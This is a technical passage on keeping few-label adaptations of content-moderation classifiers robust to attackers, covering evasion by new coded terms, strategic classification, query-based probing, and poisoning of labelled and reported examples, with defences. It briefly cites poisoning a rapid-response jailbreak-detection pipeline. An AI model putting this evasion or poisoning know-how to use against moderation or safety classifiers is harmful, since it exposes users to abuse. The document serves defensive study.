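The theory behind adaptation assumes a fixed target domain. In Kuzborskij and Orabona's bound, the labelled examples and the classifier's later inputs come from the same distribution, and the source classifier's risk R(f′) is a property of that distribution. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing what to post after seeing how the classifier behaves.

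The team then needs to know the highest risk among all the domains that the attacker has the resources to move to, so estimating R(f′) once is not enough. The error on the labelled set also becomes a poor guide to future error. Suppose the adapted classifier catches 90% of harmful posts like the labelled ones, but attackers then switch 40% of harmful posts to a tactic that it catches only 5% of the time. The real recall falls to 56%, while the estimate from the labelled set is still 90%.

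Attackers don't have to understand the classifier for this to happen. Suppose spammers use ten tactics equally often, and the classifier catches 95% of posts that use any of the first nine but only 10% of posts that use the tenth, for an overall recall of 86.5%. If the spammers copy whatever got through after each round, two thirds of the second round's posts use the tenth tactic, and recall falls to 38% in that round and 12% in the third.

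### Where the correction has no effect

The adaptive SVM's correction is w = Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i), a weighted sum of the labelled examples' feature vectors. With a linear kernel, the correction therefore gives zero weight to any feature that is zero in every labelled example.

To see what this means for evasion, add a third feature, x3, to the two-post example. It counts uses of a second coded term, which neither labelled post contains. The labelled posts become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), and the adapted classifier is

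f = 2x1 + 2x2 + 0·x3 − 1

A post that uses only the second term, (1, 0, 0, 1), scores −1, as it did before the adaptation. Raising C or labelling a hundred more posts that use only the first term doesn't change this. The team needs at least one labelled post that contains the second term.

Twenty labelled examples span at most 20 dimensions. If the features are counts of 10,000 different words, there are at least 9,980 independent directions in which a post can change without changing its correction. The attacker also has to keep the source classifier's score low, which rules out some of these directions but leaves many.

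Any method that penalises the length of a linear correction puts no weight on features absent from the labelled target examples, because that weight would increase the penalty without improving the fit. This is sensible under natural drift, since a word that doesn't appear in twenty random posts is probably not very common in the new domain, and ignoring it does little harm. But an attacker can make a rare word common within a day.

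Features from a language model can help, because they may represent the two coded terms as similar. Suppose each term has a feature vector of length 1 and the inner product of the two vectors is 0.6. The correction that adds 2 to the score for the first term then adds 1.2 for the second. This raises the post's score from −1 to 0.2, so the classifier narrowly catches it. With an inner product below 0.5, the classifier would still miss the post. The attacker can choose a term that the language model has never seen used in this sense, and the inner product will then probably be too low.

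A correction with a Gaussian kernel reaches every post, but it fades quickly with distance. At γ = 0.1, a post at distance 5 from a labelled example gets exp(−0.1 × 25), or about 8%, of that example's correction. A correction that adds 2 to the labelled post's score therefore adds only 0.16 at distance 5, so a harmful post there with a score of −1 would rise only to −0.84. When each feature records whether a word is present, two posts are 5 apart if they differ in 25 words, so a rewritten sales pitch can easily be that far away. Reducing γ to 0.01 would raise the 8% to 78%, but harmless posts at the same distance would get the same increase.

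The synthetic attacks in Rapid Response get around both limits by adding examples that nobody has observed yet. They work to the extent that the language model can predict the attacker's next variation from the last one.

### Spam filtering as a game

A team can try to anticipate an attacker's changes instead of reacting to each one. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In the simplest version, their simulated spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added to it, so it could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

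An ordinary naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from individual words, missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that identifies which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into each message it receives, and adds up their probabilities. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and flagged no legitimate ones.

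This filter had a large advantage because it was designed with exact knowledge of the spammer's options, the cost of each change and the value of success, while the spammer assumed that the ordinary filter was still in place. The advantage was smaller when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones. In that case, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

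Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. Those words then became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them that way and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the next filter treated them as signs of legitimate mail again.

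The team would escape this cycle at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists when each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the general case open. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton studied the same question when both sides update repeatedly.

### Building the attacker's costs into the classifier

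*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) looks for classifiers that still work after everyone has seen them. In its game, one player publishes a classifier, and the other can then alter an input, at a cost, before it is classified. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 units to the second player, who therefore alters the input only if doing so costs less than 2 units.

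Their main result concerns separable costs, where moving from x to y costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, each input has a single cost value, and moving to an input with a higher value costs the difference. The best classifier is then a threshold on that value, set high enough to allow for gaming. Suppose a marketplace wants sellers with more than 6 months of trading history, each month costs 1 unit to fake, and acceptance is worth 2 units to a seller. If the marketplace publishes a threshold of 6 months, any seller with more than 4 can profitably reach it. With a threshold of 8, only sellers who really have more than 6 months can.

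The drawback is that an honest seller with 7 months of history has to fake another month or be turned away. The method relies on deserving people gaming the classifier too. Most people don't rewrite harmless posts to satisfy a moderation system, so the stricter threshold would block some of those posts. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a variant that fits moderation better, in which only members of the unwanted class adapt.

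Separable costs also describe attackers' tactics poorly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, for any two inputs, they make it free to change at least one into the other. But a drug seller who switches from one coded term to another loses the buyers who don't know the new one, and would lose buyers again by switching back. Hardt and colleagues proved that without the assumption of separable costs, getting close to the best possible classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist for every case.

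They tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature, assigning 0.1 per unit to writing more words and 1 to gaining followers or removing a link. A spam message may be useless without its link. They chose these values by judgement and simulated the spammers' responses. Their classifier outperformed a linear SVM even when spammers gamed the features only slightly and the estimates of their losses were fairly inaccurate.

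This suggests basing a delta function on features that the attacker needs, such as a link, a payment address or a way for buyers to make contact. Such a correction should last longer than one based on wording, even if it ranks the labelled examples slightly worse. A correction based on wording is easy to learn from a few posts, but attackers can easily evade it.

### When repeated retraining settles

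Many teams don't model the attacker and just keep retraining. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this process converges. Let θ be the classifier's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In each round, the team chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous classifier. Retraining has converged when it returns the classifier already in use.

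They proved that it settles on a single classifier if

ε < μ/β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance the examples must move to turn one into the other. The constant β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance from the final classifier by at most εβ/μ.

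In a simple example, a filter has one parameter θ, its weight on a coded term. Spammers use the term less when the filter penalises it more, so the best weight on the current data is 2 − εθ. With squared loss, μ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If ε = 0.5 and θ starts at 2, retraining gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.25, and approaches 1.33. If ε = 1, θ alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely, much like the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues observed.

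Retraining can fail to settle whenever ε is μ/β or more. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that the same limit applies when a team takes small gradient steps instead of retraining fully. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) derives a weaker condition, ε < μ/((1 − α)β), which matches the original when α = 0. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if the loss or the data fail to meet any of the conditions.

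An adaptive SVM does not meet the smoothness condition because its hinge loss has a corner, so β has no finite value. A team could use a smooth loss instead. The penalty on the length of the correction would then provide the upward curvature, so a stronger penalty makes retraining more likely to settle. But it also shrinks the corrections, possibly too much to catch the new tactic.

Attackers are a more serious obstacle because if a slightly higher weight makes one tactic unprofitable, everyone using it may switch to another at the same time. The data then jump after a tiny change in the parameters, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two changes. Perdomo and colleagues also require the same classifier to produce the same data whenever it is deployed, but this condition fails when attackers learn from experience.

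When harmful posts are rare, the condition can look easier to meet than it is. If one post in 1,000 is harmful and every harmful post moves by a distance of 5, the traffic as a whole moves by at most 0.005. Retraining on random traffic might therefore stabilize while the classifier misses nearly all the harmful posts. In a labelled set where 30% of the posts are harmful, the same change moves the data by up to 1.5, which is 300 times the limit for random traffic.

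A few dozen labels are also far fewer than the theoretical guarantee requires. When the team retrains on samples, the number sufficient to guarantee convergence grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))^n, where n is the number of dimensions in the data and δ is how close the result should be to the stable classifier. If εδ = 0.1, going from 3 dimensions to 10 multiplies that number by ten million. Much less data may be enough in practice, but a team with 40 labelled posts can't rely on the guarantee.

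A stable classifier may still perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, such a classifier is close to the best that a team can achieve once people have responded to it. But if attackers can easily make harmful posts look exactly like harmless ones, the best achievable result is still poor.

| Model | Assumptions about attackers | Situation in moderation |
|---|---|---|
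| Dalvi and colleagues | Each side knows the other's costs and gains | The team can only guess them, and they differ between attackers |
| Hardt and colleagues | Attackers know the classifier, the team knows their costs, and those costs are separable | Attackers learn the classifier only approximately, and switching between tactics can cost something in both directions |
| Perdomo and colleagues | No particular costs, but the response changes smoothly and follows a fixed rule | Attackers can switch suddenly and improve with practice |

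### How many queries an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that attackers know the classifier. Their attacker can submit inputs and see only whether the classifier flags each one. The attacker also knows the features, can construct any input, and starts with one flagged input and one that gets through. The attacker tries to find an input that gets through while compromising the intended message as little as possible.

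Lowd and Meek proved that, for linear classifiers, the number of queries an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest possible cost. When the features are yes-or-no and each change costs the same, the attacker can find an input that costs at most twice the minimum. They also showed that determining which yes-or-no features can affect the decision is NP-hard, so a classifier can be easy to evade even when it is very hard to reconstruct in full.

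The experiment tested two linear spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker could change words from one of three lists, and the experiment included 1,000 searches for each combination of filter and list.

| Words the attacker could change | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 English words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
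| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

More than half of the successful searches found a message within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and all of them found one within 50%. These figures exclude searches that failed at the first step, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knew about spam filtering to need far fewer queries.

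Lowd and Meek's theorems cover an adaptive SVM with a linear source and a linear delta function, because it is a linear classifier. The theorems don't cover neural classifiers, so a team can't use them to work out how many queries a guard model could withstand. Lowd and Meek also didn't test a filter that changes during the search, though they asked whether the knowledge needed to defeat a classifier would stay useful over time.

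Most of what an attacker has learned about a source classifier probably also holds after an adaptive SVM has adapted it, because the method makes the smallest correction that fits the labels. A classifier bought from a vendor that sells to anyone is even more exposed, because an attacker can become a customer and study it without ever posting on the team's platform.

### What defences cost honest users

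The first defence is to reveal less. Withholding scores hides how close an input came to the threshold, but Lowd and Meek's attacker worked without scores. A platform can also delay or hide its decisions so that the attacker doesn't know which posts got through. But people whose posts it removed by mistake then find out late or never, and they can't appeal until they do. Hardt and colleagues add that information about a classifier may leak, and that regulation sometimes requires transparency.

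When the source classifier is a black box, customers need its scores to adapt it. A vendor that returns only yes or no to everyone therefore prevents honest customers from adapting the classifier, while protecting it only slightly. Giving scores only to customers whose identity the vendor has checked is a better compromise, although it excludes small or anonymous projects.

Rate limits slow probing, but how much depends on how hard it is to open many accounts. At 100 posts a day, one account would need 90 days to make 9,000 queries, while a hundred accounts could make them in less than a day. The limit also affects honest users. If one in 1,000 of a platform's 10 million honest users tries to post more than 100 times on a busy day, the limit blocks some posts from 10,000 people. This is most likely during an election or a disaster, when fast posting matters most.

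Account signals such as age, payment history and links to other accounts are harder to change than the wording of a post. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) reports a simulation of account bans with 100 honest AI agents and 10 that committed fraud. In each of five rounds, the researchers removed 20% of the malicious agents, and the remaining ones used the banned agents' public behaviour to adjust their own. The detector's average recall fell from about 90% to 75%, and it banned no honest agents.

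The decline is modest compared with the collapse of the naive Bayes filter, but simulated agents may adapt less well than people whose income depends on it. There were also no false bans, but with only 100 honest accounts tested, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 bans on a platform with a million honest users. Account signals also count against people who have just joined, share a device with their family, or opened a new account to get away from a stalker. Using these signals to decide which posts to review first does less harm than using them to block posts automatically.

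### Response time and the life of a tactic

If prevention fails, the damage depends on how fast the team responds. Suppose each new tactic evades the classifier until the team adapts it d days later, and attackers use each tactic for T days. The current tactic then works for a fraction d/T of the time, capped at 1. A two-day response leaves the platform exposed 20% of the time if tactics last ten days, and 67% of the time if they last three.

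The exposed share matters because recall is much lower before the classifier adapts than after. Suppose the classifier misses 80% of posts using a new tactic before it adapts and 10% afterward, and adapting takes two days. If posts arrive at a steady rate, it misses 24% overall when tactics last ten days and 57% when they last three.

The d days include noticing the tactic, collecting labels, retraining, testing and release. When labels are scarce, collecting them can be the slowest step. If the team wants ten labelled examples and users report two a day, it waits five days before retraining. An attacker who posts less often does less harm per day but lengthens this wait.

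The model treats T as fixed, but attackers often change tactics because their old ones have stopped working. If attackers need s days to notice and switch, T is d + s and the exposed share is d/(d + s). With d = 2 and s = 1, the share is 67%, as before. Cutting the response to one day reduces the share only to 50%, whereas keeping T fixed at three days would give 33%.

This may overstate attackers' power, because they also pay for each change, and a faster response makes them pay more often. Suppose a new tactic costs $600 to develop and earns $100 a day until the team blocks it. It makes a profit only if it lasts more than six days. If the team takes ten days to respond, the attacker makes $400 per tactic. If the team takes five, the attacker loses $100. Halving the response time could therefore end the attack, even though each new tactic works until the team responds.

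The reply holds for attackers who bear the whole cost themselves. But if twenty attackers share a tactic, each pays $30 and recovers it in less than eight hours. If adaptation makes the classifier stop detecting a tactic from last year, attackers can bring it back at almost no cost, as the simulated spammer did with its discarded words. This is another reason to keep examples of old tactics in the labelled set.

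Recent evidence from fraud suggests both that costs matter to attackers and that attackers adapt to defences. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes how economic returns have shaped spam, and how cheap CAPTCHA-solving services have adapted to undermine that defence. Scammers also drop conversations that look suspicious or unprofitable, so costs affect their choices. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with people who deliberately engage tech-support scammers to waste their time or expose them. Participants said that scammers had changed their remote-access software, moved from money mules towards cryptocurrency, and mixed several types of scam within a single call. They also said that scammers watch the videos that expose them and adjust their behaviour.

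These interviews show that scammers can change their wording, tools and payment methods in response to defences, but the interviewees are a small group of observers who see only part of the business. Neither paper measures how long a tactic lasts or what it costs to replace, so a team has to estimate T from its own records. It can use the dates of the first and last confirmed posts for each past tactic, but the true first post probably came earlier, before anyone knew what to look for.

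## Attackers who supply the examples used for adaptation

Attackers can also interfere with the adaptation, because some of the material a team labels comes from outsiders. They may want the adapted classifier to miss a certain kind of harmful post, or to flag harmless posts by a competitor or a community they dislike.

### How outsiders' material gets in

Because anyone can report a post, a group of users can fill the report queue with one community's posts, and a hurried reviewer may accept the reporters' account of what those posts mean. Appeals supply many of the difficult harmless examples, and they come with the poster's explanation. If a team labels flagged traffic, the people who write flagged posts largely decide what the reviewers see. Making synthetic variants of a contaminated example multiplies the contamination. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) showed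 that poisoning a rapid-response pipeline can cause both false alarms and missed jailbreaks. The stored prompts used to set a threshold are exposed too, and Shire and Kim include insiders who can edit them among the possible attackers.

Correct labels don't prevent these attacks. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who wrote 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter unusable, even though those messages were correctly labeled as spam.

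### Why few labels make poisoning worse

With few labels, each example has more influence on the classifier, and there are fewer clean examples to outweigh a bad one. Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, using images from five classes with five labelled examples per class. They mislabelled some examples in each class and tested several classifiers, including a linear one and one that averages each class's features and picks the class with the nearest average.

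| Wrong labels per class | Linear classifier | Nearest average | Nearest average, wrong examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 58.4% | 62.4% | 66.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 51.4% | 62.6% |

Two randomly mislabeled examples per class lowered the nearest-average classifier's accuracy by about 17 points. Removing those examples would have lowered it by only about 6, so most of the loss came from the wrong labels rather than from having fewer correct examples. Accuracy fell further, to 47.8%, when all the mislabeled examples in a class came from the same other class, a pattern an attacker can aim for.

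In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. When about one example in n is poisoned, a random set of n will probably include a poisoned one. They prove the conjecture for several simplified problems, but not in general.

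The rule applies to each input separately. A source classifier that already recognises an old tactic needs few new labels for it, so poisoning should do less damage there than with a new tactic. If a coded term appears in one labelled example in ten, a learner needs about ten examples to see it once, so a set of 20 could tolerate roughly two poisoned ones at best.

### One wrong label in the worked example

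The example with coded terms shows how one wrong label spreads. Each post is again a vector (1, x1, x2, x3), but x3 now counts a harmless community's slang. The source classifier is still f_s = 2x1 − 1. The labelled set contains the abusive post (1, 0, 1, 0), the harmless post (1, 0, 0, 0), and a harmless post that uses the slang, (1, 0, 0, 1), but is wrongly labelled abusive.

All three posts have a source score of −1. With C = 4, the adaptive SVM fits all three labels exactly. The weights α are 2 for the abusive post, 4 for the harmless post and 2 for the wrongly labelled one, so the correction is

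w = 2·(1, 0, 1, 0) − 4·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 2·(1, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 2, 2)

and the adapted classifier is

f = 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 1

Any post that uses the slang now scores at least 1, so the classifier flags the whole community. The wrong label doesn't change the scores of posts without the slang.

One correctly labelled copy of the slang post undoes this, because the two labels cancel out and slang posts go back to −1. But if the attacker gets a second wrongly labelled copy into the set, the wrong labels outnumber the correct one and the effect returns. The labelling mix recommended earlier includes 80 random posts. If the community's slang appears in one post in 200, the chance that those 80 include at least one slang post is only 33%.

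### Limiting the influence of each example

The adaptive SVM caps every α_i at C, so example i's own term in the correction, α_i y_i K(x, x_i), has magnitude at most C·|K(x, x_i)|. With a linear kernel, K can be large for long posts, but scaling every feature vector to length 1 keeps the term's magnitude within C.

The bound doesn't cover the example's indirect effects. In the worked example, the wrong label's own term adds 4 to a slang post's score, but the harmless post's weight also rises from 2 to 4, which subtracts 2, so the net increase is 2.

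Lowering C tightens the bound, but it applies equally to good and bad labels:

| C | Ordinary post | Post with the coded term | Post with the slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two columns are identical because the two posts have the same role in the training problem, so no value of C catches the coded term without also flagging the slang. A moderately low C can make the results worse. At C = 1, the cap stops the single harmless example from offsetting both posts labelled abusive, so ordinary posts reach the threshold of 0. More harmless examples from random traffic would prevent that, but they wouldn't separate the slang from the coded term unless some of them contained the slang.

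### How much data an attacker has to control

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated what share of the data an attacker must supply to mislead a simple detector that keeps learning. The detector stores the average of its training inputs, flags any input more than a distance r from that average, and updates the average with each new input it accepts. The attacker knows exactly how the detector works and can add inputs, but can't change anyone else's. The attacker tries to shift the average until the detector accepts a particular harmful input.

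If the detector keeps all its old data, the number of inputs the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move, but the old data also slow the detector's adjustment to real changes. If it keeps a fixed number n of inputs, i inputs from the attacker can move the average by i/n of the radius. In tests on real web traffic where the attacker supplied all the new inputs, replacing at most 35% of the training inputs was enough for the attack to succeed.

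An attacker who controls only part of the traffic has a harder task, because harmless inputs keep moving the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new inputs, the expected shift cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) of the radius, however long the attack lasts. With a 5% share, the limit is 0.053 of the radius. For the 20 types of web attack that Kloft and Laskov examined, the required shift was between 0.058 and 0.179 of the radius. The attacker would therefore need between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, which Kloft and Laskov round to 5 to 20%.

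This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every harmless input. In practice, as the average moves, the detector starts to flag some harmless inputs and stops learning from them, which increases the attacker's share of what it does learn from. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to cap the false-positive rate at α. If the rate goes above the cap, the team restores a safe version of the detector and temporarily switches off learning. The limit on the expected shift is then

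[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 when the detector accepts everything, so a strict cap preserves most of the protection. The theory predicted that a simulated attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These percentages are reassuring for a busy website but much less so for few-label adaptation. The risk depends on the attacker's share of the training examples, and 15% of a 20-label set is three posts. Somebody who writes a tiny fraction of a platform's posts can still supply much of its report queue. The formulas also apply only to a detector based on an average, so they can't be used to calculate what share would be enough against an adaptive SVM.

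A false-positive cap is still useful for adapted classifiers, but measuring the rate takes a lot of harmless data. By Berlin's planning rule, measuring a rate of 0.5% to within half its value takes about 3,200 harmless examples. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period, such as 24 hours, and checking the false-positive rate before the detector learns from that data.

A cap on the overall false-positive rate could easily miss the damage in the slang example. If the community writes 0.1% of all harmless posts, flagging all of them raises that rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 1.1%. The team would have to measure the rate separately for the communities most likely to be targets.

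### Recording sources and relabelling

A team can record where each labelled example came from, including the route, the account, the campaign and the people who reported and labelled it. It can then limit how many examples any one account or group of reporters contributes. If it discovers an attack, it can remove every example from the source of the attack and adapt the classifier again.

Independent relabelling means that another reviewer labels each example without seeing the report, the appeal or the first label. This is easier with few labels, because each extra opinion on 40 posts takes only 40 more judgements. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of mislabelling a post and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both be wrong only 1% of the time. But two reviewers who don't know a community's slang can easily make the same mistake, so at least one should know the community.

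Wang, Zou and Jia (2024) acknowledge in *FCert* that an attacker may be unable to poison a small set of examples from a trusted source. They also found it very hard to spot a poisoned image by eye when its label was correct. Relabelling can't catch such an example, so the team adapting the classifier has to rely on knowing who supplied it.

### Testing the effect of each example

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new example before training on it. Their method trains a filter with and without the example and compares the results on trusted messages. They used 20 training messages and 50 validation messages in each test and averaged the effect over five random draws.

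The method caught every message from the broad attacks on the spam filter and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while no ordinary spam message caused an increase of more than 4.4. But the method failed against attacks aimed at one specific future message, because the damage didn't show up in the validation messages.

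The test has the same weakness in the slang example. If the trusted set contains no slang posts, adding the wrong label doesn't change any of its scores, so the test misses the problem. Even if 1% of harmless posts used the slang, a random sample of 50 harmless posts would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. The trusted set therefore needs examples from communities that attackers might target. The team also has to collect the trusted set separately from the examples under test, because an attacker who can contaminate both can hide the damage.

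Leave-one-out refitting needs no trusted labels. The team leaves out one example at a time, refits the classifier, and counts how many decisions change on unlabelled traffic. An SVM with 40 labels needs 40 quick refits. Examples whose removal changes many decisions are worth rechecking.

However, an example can have a large effect without being bad. In the worked example, removing the wrong label stops the classifier from flagging the slang, and removing the abusive post stops it from catching the coded term. A reviewer has to decide which change is an improvement. An automatic rule that rejected influential examples would tend to remove the only evidence of a new tactic.

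Duplicates can also hide an attack from this test. If the set contains two copies of the wrongly labelled post, removing one leaves the classifier unchanged because its weight shifts to the other copy. Teams should therefore leave out all the examples from one account or campaign at a time.

### Why splitting 20 labels doesn't work

A certified defence guarantees that a classifier's decision on a given input will not change if the attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides this guarantee by splitting the training data into k parts, training one classifier on each and taking a vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

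If the winning class leads by v votes, adding or removing up to about v/2 training examples, rounded down, cannot change the decision. Replacing an example or changing its label counts as one removal and one addition. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, which has 50,000 training images, the method guaranteed for at least half of the test images that up to nine additions or removals would not change its decision.

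With 20 labels and five parts, each classifier learns from about four examples. If there are ten harmful and ten harmless examples, each part has about a 20% chance of missing one class, so on average one of the five classifiers is trained on only one class. Even a unanimous vote tolerates only two added examples or one changed label.

The method is even less suitable for learning a new tactic, because splitting mainly protects decisions that the source classifier already makes firmly. Suppose three of the 20 labelled posts contain a new coded term. If each part adapts the source classifier separately, a part without any of those posts will probably still treat the term as harmless, as the source classifier does. The three posts land in three different parts only 48% of the time. Otherwise, at most two classifiers learn the term, and they are outvoted. Even in the best case the vote is only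 3 to 2, so the result is not guaranteed to hold if an attacker adds a single example.

Overlapping parts don't solve this. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) places each example in several parts so that more classifiers can vote, but the average part stays the same size. More efficient learners help more. Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the splitting method's guaranteed robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign benchmark just by using different altered copies of the training images. A strong source classifier or better features might have a similar effect, but neither can supply information about a tactic missing from a part's examples.

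### A certified method for a few labels

FCert uses all the labelled examples together instead of splitting them. It turns each input into features with a large pretrained model and measures the distance from a new input to every labelled example. For each class, it drops the K′ smallest and K′ largest distances and averages the rest, then picks the class with the smallest average.

For example, if the distances to five harmful examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and K′ is 1, the average of the middle three is 3. An attacker who controls one of these examples can raise that average to at most 4. If the same kind of attack can't lower the harmless class's average to 4 or below, the decision is safe. With five examples per class, FCert can tolerate at most two bad ones in each class, and fewer when the classes are close together.

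Wang and colleagues report that FCert was about as accurate as standard few-shot methods without an attack, and that it gave stronger guarantees than splitting. But their standard image test used only 100 images per dataset (20 batches of five), so small differences in accuracy are uncertain. FCert also needs features that place examples of the same class close together. In Liang and colleagues' test, which used a much smaller network, replacing the average with a median raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point when two labels in five were wrong.

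Harmful posts often don't form one close group. If only two of the five harmful examples use a new tactic and K′ is 2, FCert drops the distances to those two when it scores another post using that tactic, so it discards the useful examples as outliers, just as it would poisoned ones. A team could make each tactic its own class, but it would then need at least three labelled examples of every tactic to tolerate a single bad example.

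## Testing, releasing and monitoring an adapted classifier

Even with these defences, only a test on posts not used for adaptation can show whether the adapted classifier is good enough to use. When labels are scarce, the test set is small too.

### What a small test set can support

Suppose the adapted classifier flags none of 300 random harmless posts. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

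p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

A test on about 300 posts without an error supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, because a classifier with a higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time. For n posts without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Recall works the same way. A classifier with recall r catches 20 out of 20 harmful posts with probability r^20, which equals 5% when r = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86. A perfect score on 20 posts therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a recall above about 86%. With one miss, that lower bound drops to about 78%.

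| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Posts needed with no errors | Posts needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

Many evaluation tools instead report the average plus or minus two standard errors. For a score of 20 out of 20, that error bar is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of known difficulty and found that even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software can compute.

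These calculations assume independent posts. If the 20 harmful posts come from four campaigns, and the classifier catches or misses each campaign as a whole, the team has only four independent tests. Passing all four supports only the claim that recall is above 47%. If the team uses the test set to pick the best of several versions, it also can't report that version's score as if it had tested only one. If five versions each have a true recall of 86% and make independent mistakes, there is a 22% chance that at least one catches all 20 posts.

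The limits also apply only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. The 300 random posts represent random traffic, and 20 posts from the report queue represent the harm people report. The limits also depend on the accuracy of reviewers' labels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In moderation, reviewers who can see that the classifier flagged a post may agree with it for that reason, so the team should hide its decision from them.

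### Checking for forgotten tactics

Without the source data, a team can't directly measure whether the adapted classifier still catches old tactics. For an adaptive SVM, it can at least calculate how far any score could have moved. The correction at x is w·φ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the length of φ(x) is √K(x, x). So

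|f(x) − f_s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · √K(x, x)

With a Gaussian kernel, also called an RBF kernel, K(x, x) is always 1. No score can then move by more than ‖w‖, and every input whose source score is larger than ‖w‖ in absolute value keeps its decision. The team can compute ‖w‖ from the labelled target examples alone:

‖w‖² = Σ Σ α_i α_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)

If the team also moves the threshold from 0 to t, the source score has to exceed ‖w‖ + |t|.

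This can preserve detection of posts the team has deleted, provided someone kept their scores. Suppose ‖w‖ is 2.2 and, in the old logs, 70% of last year's confirmed harmful posts scored above 2.5. The adapted classifier would still flag at least that 70%.

The bound is often too loose to help. SVM training only requires scores of at least 1 or at most −1, so many source scores lie close to those values, and the bound can't guarantee that those posts keep their predicted labels after a correction with ‖w‖ = 2. The bound also grows with the number of separate corrections. If the classifier corrects nine missed posts that are far apart, each with α = 2, then ‖w‖ = √(9 × 2²) = 6, although the score near any one of them rises by only about 2. With a linear kernel, longer posts have a larger √K(x, x), which also raises the bound. In the two-post example, the bound allows a change of 2.8 for a post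 with one known abusive term, but the actual change is zero.

A tighter bound applies to losing an old detection, the error that matters most here. A Gaussian kernel is never negative, so only harmless labelled examples can lower a score, and together they lower it by at most the sum of their α values. If two harmless examples each have α = 0.5 in the case above, every post with a source score of 1 or more stays flagged. The general bound guarantees this only for source scores above 6.

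Both bounds cover only whether decisions change, so the adapted classifier will still miss a harmful post that the source classifier confidently missed. Neither bound applies to a fine-tuned neural network.

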